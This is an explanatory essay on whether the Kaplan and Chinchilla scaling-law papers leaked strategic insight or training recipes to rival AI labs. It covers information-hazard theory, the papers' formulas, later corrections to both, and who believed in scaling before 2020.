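# Publishing that scaling works versus publishing how to scale

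## Knowing that a method works and knowing how to carry it out

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies build chatbots and coding assistants on these models, and since about 2018 they have improved the models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. The improvement is fairly regular, so researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of small training runs and use it to estimate how well a much larger run will do. Researchers at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, published scaling laws for language models in 2020 in a paper known as the Kaplan paper. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, revised them in 2022 in the Chinchilla paper.

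A rival who read those papers could learn that spending far more on training would probably keep bringing better results, and could also learn some of the detail of how to do the training. Some people who worry about the pace of AI development came to think that the first kind of knowledge sped it up more than the second, and that the laboratories should have kept the first to themselves. Whether they are right depends on how useful each kind of knowledge is, and to whom.

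### What training a language model involves

A modern language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights start out as roughly random numbers, so the model at first outputs gibberish.

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually comes next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

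Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Researchers average this over a large body of text. Some prefer to quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of 10, which means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after this first stage of training. It does not depend on the second stage, in which developers reward good answers to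 teach the model to solve problems and be helpful.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Background for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* (Cottier, 2022). Training runs have grown much larger since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of development alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

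Developers also have to choose the hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts. These include the learning rate, which governs how much each update changes the model's parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. A bad choice can ruin an expensive run. Cottier calculates that GPT-3's parameters alone fill about 350 gigabytes of memory, while the best AI chip on the market in 2022 held 80. Anyone who wanted to train such a model therefore also had to do the engineering needed to split it across many chips and coordinate them.

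The training recipe consists of the network architecture, hyperparameters, data preparation, code and engineering methods. The strategic insight is the knowledge that the approach works, in this case that larger models trained with more compute keep improving predictably.

Someone who downloads a released model's weights can run it without knowing how its makers trained it or whether a bigger one would be better. A product is also different from the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. People who try a product see what it can do but learn almost nothing about the recipe. They may well pick up some of the strategic insight, even if they would never open a technical paper. But a product shows one model at one size, while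 a scaling law can be used to predict how models that nobody has built yet will perform.

### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the terms people usually use to discuss this subject. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the kind of information communicated. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible can encourage others to try. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent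 that is already public, because this narrows the vast number of options that someone looking for ways to do harm would otherwise have to search.

A training recipe is a data hazard, if it is a hazard at all, while the claim that scaling works is an idea hazard. Essays that explained the implications of the published results to a wider audience may be attention hazards. One such essay, Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), reproduced curves that were already public in the Kaplan paper.

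Bostrom's terms do not fit this case perfectly. A scaling law is a formula with fitted numbers, which makes it data, but most of its strategic importance comes from the general idea. His definition also covers only true information, whereas OpenAI published good evidence for a forecast, and nobody in 2020 knew that the trend would hold over several more factors of ten. Bostrom also points out that secrecy carries a risk, because a rival who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

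The idea that the secret most worth keeping is that something can be done is much older than language models. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, second edition 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish. In the same way, he wrote, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He concluded that the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that it had given this away freely. He thought little of the "know-how" that Americans believed they alone possessed, and expected others to need only a few years once they knew the problem had an answer.

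His fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and the reason he gave for his confidence matters more. He said that scientific talent and laboratories were already spread widely around the world, which is much less true of chips in the tens of thousands. Scaling is also a matter of degree, whereas a bomb either goes off or doesn't. A bigger language model works better by some amount and at some price, and a rival has to know something about both before the news that scaling works is much use.

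Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, restated Wiener's point in modern terms in February 2019, just after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI cited the danger of misuse and released only a much smaller version of the model, along with code. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that showing that a problem has a solution is generally the hard part in technology, and that solving a specific engineering problem is easier. GPT-2 fit his argument because it contained no real algorithmic leap. It was mainly a larger version of a model that the same team had published months earlier, so the news was how much the increase in size had achieved. Howard had been warning about misuse of such models for some time, and by his account the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what they could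 do.

In his post, he also estimated the cost of getting round OpenAI's restriction. The earlier model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so eighty rented chips might train it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected that nobody would manage it for at least a couple of months. But OpenAI had published code and described how to assemble the dataset, and his estimate relies on both. GPT-2 is therefore a poor test of how far a rival could get knowing only that the method works.

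### One sentence or a complete manual

Real publications nearly always mix the two kinds of knowledge, so a hypothetical case helps to separate them. Suppose a rival laboratory receives one of two documents. The first is a single sentence, from a source the laboratory trusts, reporting that loss keeps falling on the same trend at a thousand times today's compute. The second is a complete manual for a training run of that size, with no information about whether the result is worth the cost.

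Suppose a company has money, chips and good engineers, but its managers expect bigger models to hit a ceiling. In this invented example, a training run costs $100 million and brings in $1 billion only if scaling works as hoped and the team manages to carry it out. The managers put the chance that scaling works at 0.1, and the chance that the team can carry it out if it does at 0.5. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million, which is half the cost, so they do nothing. If a published statement that scaling works raises the 0.1 to 0.9, the expected return becomes $450 million and the company goes ahead, with an expected profit of $350 million. If a manual on how to scale instead raises the 0.5 to 0.9, the expected return is $90 million, which is still less than the cost, so the company doesn't go ahead.

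A well-funded developer that believes in scaling puts the chance that the method works at 0.9 and its own chance of carrying it out at 0.5. It is already training, so a published statement that scaling works adds nothing. Instructions for how to scale would raise its expected profit from $350 million to $710 million, and in practice would also save it months of failed runs.

The poor believer, perhaps a university group with $5 million, gets little directly from either document. It already believes that scaling works, and good engineering advice will not cut the price of a $100 million run to $5 million. A released model would help it more than either document. It might also show the sentence to somebody with money, who may well be a rich doubter.

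Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reached a similar ordering by a different route. They argued that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less capable actors, because more capable ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot pay for training. The argument is theoretical, with no measurements behind it, and concerns deliberate misuse rather than competition between laboratories. The rich doubter does not quite fit the zone, since such a company could have run the experiments but did not think them worth running.

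*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) notes that people can profit from an idea if they own an asset that complements it. For example, a new extraction technique benefits a mining company that owns ore it could not reach before. A company with large data centres benefits in the same way when it learns that more compute produces better models.

The experiment overstates the sentence's value in some ways. The sentence is about loss, so a sceptic can accept it and still doubt that lower loss brings abilities anyone will pay for. The experiment also assumes that the rival trusts the source, which makes the sentence much more persuasive. In practice, a laboratory persuades sceptics by showing results from many models of different sizes and explaining how it got them, which reveals some of the method. Similarly, a detailed manual for an enormous run suggests that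 somebody thought the run worth doing.

If the rich doubter receives both documents, the expected profit is $710 million. The sentence alone was worth $350 million and the manual alone nothing, so their separate effects add up to about half of the joint one. The other $360 million requires both documents. The manual adds nothing if it arrives first and $360 million if it arrives second. Insight and recipe are complements, so the share of a speed-up that one of them caused can't be defined without knowing what else the recipient already had. This effect is weaker for a laboratory whose engineers can work out the recipe themselves, because the sentence alone gives them most of the benefit and the manual mainly saves them time and money.

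### What makes a publication hazardous

The hazard of a publication depends on its counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier something happened than it would have without the publication. If a rival would have reached the same conclusion from its own experiments four months later, the paper saved it four months at most. The hazard also depends on how many actors the publication speeds up and what kind they are, since a year's head start for one company with data centres differs from a year's head start for fifty university groups. The harm that the acceleration does also matters, and all of this has to be weighed against the publication's benefits.

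Counterfactual acceleration is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened without the publication. Two groups may reach the same result independently, partly by drawing on the same earlier work, which Cottier calls multiple discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not excuse a risky publication on the ground that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to publish, but judging whether a paper from 2020 changed what rivals did requires considering the chance that someone else would have published the same thing.

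Published research can speed up the leading developer as well as those behind it. Cottier points out that the leader is unlikely to find every insight first because research has so many branches.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the acceleration does. In 2022, Cottier's best guess was that the spread of models and methods would speed up AI capabilities overall and raise the risk of misaligned or misused systems, because more people work on capabilities than on scrutiny or safety. He did not consider this conclusion thoroughly reasoned. In 2017, Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He worried that later, openness about science and code could make the race to advanced AI so close that a developer that slowed down for safety would lose. Someone who shares neither worry will count the acceleration as a benefit.

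Secrecy also has drawbacks. Wiener described an integral equation, partly his own work, that came up in three separate military projects during the Second World War. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each team had to find the result for itself, and he estimated the delay at six months to a year, probably more. Bostrom concluded in 2011 that the best response to many information hazards is to carry on as though they did not exist.

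Laboratories still have to make this judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants laboratories to set common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Twelve days later Kaplan, who remarked that laboratories rarely share such data, responded with Anthropic's curve.

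## What the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers revealed

Both papers offer evidence that scaling works and instructions for how to scale, but in different proportions. The Kaplan paper, published by OpenAI in January 2020, made a strong case that scaling works but gave poor instructions for dividing a training budget. The Chinchilla paper, published by DeepMind in March 2022, corrected those instructions and was most useful to people who had already decided to scale.

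### OpenAI's power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports how a language model's loss changed with model size, the amount of training text and compute. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Nearly all were Transformers, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017 and that OpenAI also used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and some models were trained on only 22 million of those tokens.

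The results follow power laws. In a power law, doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor, however large the first already is. Writing N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for compute, Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss L falls as follows:

- L ∝ N^(−0.076), if the model has plenty of text and training time
- L ∝ D^(−0.095), if the model is large and text is scarce
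- L ∝ C^(−0.050), if compute is scarce and the developer divides it well between size and text

These exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The trend's regularity mattered more than its steepness because it made forecasts possible. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, the size law over six, and the data law over a little more than two. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the top of that range, although they knew the trends would have to level off eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly.

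"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. As models grew, loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell in parallel with loss on the pages from Reddit links, so the trend held beyond one test set.

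Like the power laws, the finding about shape was a strategic insight. It implied that a rival could get most of the benefit without discovering OpenAI's exact design, which made the unpublished details less valuable. The finding has limits, though, since Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, and these matched Transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

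### Bigger models, slightly more text

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute would make the model about 155 times as large and train it on about 6.5 times as much text. They also concluded that training should stop early, while the loss is still about 10% above the level at which it would settle.

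This allocation rule is part of a training recipe. The paper also gives the number of training steps, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the learning rate schedule, and a formula for the batch size. An appendix lists the constants a reader needs to calculate a model size for any budget. The paper offers much less help with engineering a very large run. Kaplan and colleagues listed splitting models across chips as a subject for further work.

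"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also warned that two of its laws contradict each other if extended far enough. The compute law predicts steady progress, but the recommended amount of text grows so slowly that the data law eventually rules that progress out. The paper put the crossing point at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, within a factor of ten either way, and predicted that its laws would break down there or earlier. That was far beyond the paper's experiments, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

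Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and they admitted they had no solid theory of why any of the scaling laws held. A well-funded but doubtful company could have read the paper closely and still decided to wait.

### DeepMind's 400 training runs

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) assumed that more compute helps and asked how best to divide it between model size and training data. They had noticed that developers kept making models larger without training them on more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens.

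The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

One method in the Chinchilla paper was to train each size of model for four different lengths and find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

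The Chinchilla paper also estimated the best model size by holding compute fixed. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, it trained models of different sizes, with the larger ones trained on less text. Plotted against size, the losses at each budget form a valley, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large was trained on too little text. The paper fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. By this method, the best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute.

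The remaining method fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N gives the best division of a compute budget C. At that minimum, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which Hoffmann and colleagues calculated as C^0.46.

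All three exponents are close to one half, so the advice was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should make the model about 32 times as large and train it on about 32 times as much text. For models near the size of the large ones of the time, this works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2. By the fixed-size method, a model as large as GPT-3 needs 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other collections of text, 0.50 for a set of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

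### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

To test the advice at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and saw more than four times as much text. Putting both models into the published formula gives these results:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND), FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
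| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Limited text accounts for more than four fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03 compared with Gopher's, but its extra text lowers it by almost 0.09. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute explains very little of the difference. Training it on 1.2 trillion tokens would match Gopher's compute, and its predicted loss would still round to 1.94.

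The improvement of 0.06 lowers the perplexity only from 7.3 to 6.9, but Chinchilla did considerably better than Gopher on many tests of ability. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, so Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language and reasoning problems, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. The gains on common-sense questions were smaller, and on one such test the two models tied at 81.8%.

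The comparison is not perfectly clean because DeepMind also changed the optimiser, how it split text into tokens, and the numerical precision of the stored parameters. The new optimiser improved results by itself. A model trained on four times as much text is also more likely to have been trained on some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench because they thought this overlap was less of a problem there. They also had only two large runs to compare. Still, Chinchilla's lead is broad enough that the advice was very probably right.

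### Who could use the Chinchilla paper

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that a laboratory with the chips and the will to train another Gopher should instead build a model a quarter of the size and train it for longer. The smaller model would perform better and need about a quarter of the memory and computing power each time it was used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for the training compute that such a switch saves. DeepMind's advice was of no use to a company that did not intend to train a large model.

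The Chinchilla paper did contain some strategic insight. It showed that a small improvement in loss could go with a large improvement in exam scores. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks, and this result bears on that question. The paper also implied that developers would soon run short of good text and need to acquire more. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger, high-quality datasets to be key to any further scaling. This mattered to any company that owned a lot of text, much as the news that scaling works mattered to companies that owned data centres.

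The formula also has a strategic use, since the gap between a model's loss and E is the most that further scaling could remove. OpenAI's power laws have no such floor, but Kaplan and colleagues conjectured, from the point where two of them cross, that the loss would level off at or before about 1.7. They warned that the numbers behind this were highly uncertain.

### How closely developers followed the 2020 advice

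*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) states that OpenAI's allocation rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) states that the conflicting estimates led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently. A rival who accepted everything in the 2020 paper therefore learned correctly that scaling works, but also adopted an allocation rule that wasted money.

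Developers do not seem to have applied the Kaplan paper's rule for model size literally. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, where they calculated that it called for 4.68 billion parameters and their own rule for 2.86 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. The same calculation for Gopher's budget gives about 480 billion parameters, but Gopher had only 280 billion. The large models of 2021 were instead alike in being trained on around 300 billion tokens, the number OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this habit to both OpenAI's scaling paper and GPT-3's training setup. Some of the wasted compute may therefore have come from copying a successful model's settings, and would have been wasted even without the rule.

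Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. DeepMind later estimated that Gopher was at least four times too large, which put it outside that range.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's mistake to its learning rate schedule, but two studies in 2024 found that this accounts for little of the disagreement. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the model does best if the rate reaches its lowest point just as training ends. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they needed to, which would distort the comparison between model size and the amount of training text.

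Pearce and Song traced most of the discrepancy between the two papers to the way OpenAI counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which converts each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their counts. The omission is negligible in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but in DeepMind's series of designs, a model with about ten million other parameters has about as many in the table. Many of OpenAI's models were that small or smaller.

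Pearce and Song tested whether this was enough to cause the error by rewriting DeepMind's formula to leave out the embedding and simulating 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. Fitting a power law to the results gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used in the formula. OpenAI had reported 0.73. The formula that generated the data has an exponent of about one half, so the counting method and the small models had produced the difference. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

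Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because the relation between size and loss looked cleaner without them. This made the relation easier to see, but it also contributed to the paper's mistaken advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data.

Porian and colleagues used a more laborious method. In more than 900 training runs, they reproduced OpenAI's result and then corrected one suspected fault after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed like this:

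| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting figure is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI's raw result was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered by estimating the effect of a better batch size. The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so leaving it out is much the same omission that Pearce and Song identified. During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. These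 models needed extra text just to get past it, which made small models seem to need more text than they really did.

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for the drop in the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues reached DeepMind's exponent without lowering the learning rate. Pearce and Song agree with them on this point and on the importance of counting properly. Pearce and Song did not notice the warm-up problem, but they used about a thousandth of the compute.

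All of these faults shrink as models grow, so anyone who repeated the experiments with larger models would have come closer to the right answer. Porian and colleagues used only about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one set of runs with a fixed schedule, around a two-thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. But they knew what they were looking for, and in 2020 and 2021 nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to suspect the rule. DeepMind's correction appeared 26 months after the original.

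OpenAI's central claim held up, but its numbers needed revision. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the loss with a power law that approaches zero. DeepMind's formula includes a floor, and the part of the loss above it falls as roughly C^(−0.16) to C^(−0.18), where C is compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Pearce and Song showed that the two formulas nearly agree for small models. They diverge for large ones, where OpenAI's would eventually predict a loss lower than is possible.

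### An error in DeepMind's formula

DeepMind's paper had a mistake of its own. The research group Epoch AI noticed that the fitted formula disagreed with the paper's other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale it called for about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again. They did this without DeepMind's data, by taking apart a chart in the paper. The position of each dot on the chart gave the size and compute of one training run, and its colour gave the loss. In this way they recovered 245 runs and used 240 of them. Their result was:

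L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The errors in Chinchilla's published fit had two causes. DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the DeepMind authors confirmed this. The paper then rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the predicted loss from limited training text by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues had also doubted the paper's stated precision, because estimating the exponent that tightly would take some 600,000 training runs.

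With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by less than half the original margin. Compute is best divided between parameters and data when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With the published constants, these are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which implies that the model was still too large for its compute budget. With the corrected constants, both are about 0.028, so Chinchilla's size was almost exactly right. DeepMind had chosen 70 billion parameters, at the top of the range suggested by its three methods, while the faulty fit had suggested 40 billion.

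The rise in the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 matters more for strategy. Further scaling could reduce Chinchilla's loss by up to 0.25 under the published constants, compared with 0.16 under the corrected ones. If the correction is right, anyone who used the original formula to estimate the remaining improvement would have overestimated it by more than half.

The episode also shows that readers can recover data on individual training runs from a published chart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) uses the same method, with 245 DeepMind runs and 38 OpenAI runs read from figures. A laboratory that publishes a detailed plot to persuade people that scaling works may also be giving them the data to work out how to scale.

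### Both laws in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have revised the recipe much more than the insight, which developers still use in close to its original form. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, states that frontier laboratories rely almost exclusively on power laws in compute to forecast the results of their largest runs.

The rule of equal growth has mostly held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the designs it lists. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter in all three. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the best model size grows as the square root of compute in both DeepMind's models and a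 separate, more recent set.

Fitting parabolas introduces a small bias, because the valleys are not exactly parabolas. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to published data for Meta's Llama 3 models. They estimated that the bias would lead a developer to choose too small a model and waste about $1.4 million of computing, a modest sum for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

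Videau and colleagues raised a more serious objection. DeepMind's formula adds the penalty for limited size to the penalty for limited text, as if neither affected the other. In several hundred training runs, they found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects suggest. OpenAI's 2020 formula had allowed for such an interaction, and DeepMind's had dropped it. The Meta team put it back with one extra exponent:

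L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is DeepMind's formula. Fitted to the smaller runs in Meta's own experiments, that formula predicted the largest ones with an average error of 5.2%. Letting k vary reduced the error to 0.7%. The two versions recommend increasingly different ratios of text to model size as budgets grow, and at the compute of today's largest runs they differ by a factor of 100. This is compatible with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, who reanalysed DeepMind's original runs, which were all far smaller. The ratio of 20 is well supported around Chinchilla's scale, but much less so far above it.

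Both laws also assume that a developer never runs out of new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to developers who have to train on the same text repeatedly, and finds that repetition eventually stops helping.

Many developers no longer aim for the ratio that DeepMind recommended, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for far longer than the ratio suggests costs more to train but less to use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists several examples. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, or nearly 900 per parameter.

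## Who knew about scaling and who believed in it

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published a scaling law before OpenAI did. They reported in December 2017 that the errors of neural networks fall predictably as training data grows, but very few people acted on the result. That history matters for judging the Kaplan paper, because a publication can leak only what its readers did not already know or believe.

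Once a finding is published, rivals no longer have to discover, guess or steal it, but they may never read it or may not believe it. The finding changes what a rival does only when someone with a budget believes it firmly enough to spend money on it. At some companies, this happened years after the first scaling results were published, so a paper's publication date is a poor guide to when it had an influence.

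### What was public before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The exponents ranged from about −0.07 to −0.35, so doubling the data removed between 5% and 22% of the error. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The curve was also flat at both ends, because a model with very little data did no better than guessing, and a model with enough data would make only the errors that no model could avoid.

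Before the Kaplan paper, OpenAI calculated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, a doubling takes two years. According to *The Openness of AI*, an investor's newsletter, the study came out in May 2018 and put the total increase at 300,000-fold. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, a period in which Moore's law would have given a sixfold increase. The study did not measure what results developers got from this compute, but readers could at least conclude that the leading laboratories kept finding bigger runs worthwhile.

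One of those runs trained DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go in 2017. *The Scaling Hypothesis* adds GPT-3 to OpenAI's chart, where AlphaGo Zero's estimated compute is about half of GPT-3's. DeepMind had therefore already paid for a run of that size, but for a different purpose.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who then worked at both the University of Alberta and DeepMind, made a broader case in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed seventy years of research on problems such as chess, Go, speech and vision. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and that general methods able to use more computation had eventually beaten those programs by a wide margin. The essay contains no scaling curves or compute budgets, so a reader who agreed with it would still not know whether the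 next tenfold increase in compute was worth buying.

Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's results. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, posted in September 2019, they fitted a single formula relating a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. The formula worked for image and language tasks, and they used small models to predict the error of larger ones. It has the same basic shape as the one in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published two and a half years later.

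By the end of 2019, a diligent reader could know that error falls as a power law with both data and model size, and that small runs predict larger ones. But only OpenAI had a scaling law for Transformers in terms of compute. This is a narrower finding than that scaling works, but it is the one a company needs to decide how much to spend.

### Why Baidu's paper set off no rush

Part of the reason is probably that Hestness and colleagues found, in the Baidu paper, that the best model size grows more slowly than the amount of data, so a manager who believed them would have looked for more data. Kaplan and colleagues later found the opposite for language models and noted the disagreement. Getting more data for translation or speech recognition meant collecting matched pairs of sentences or transcribing recordings, which is slow and expensive. But a company could enlarge a language model just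 by buying more computing time, at least while ordinary text was plentiful.

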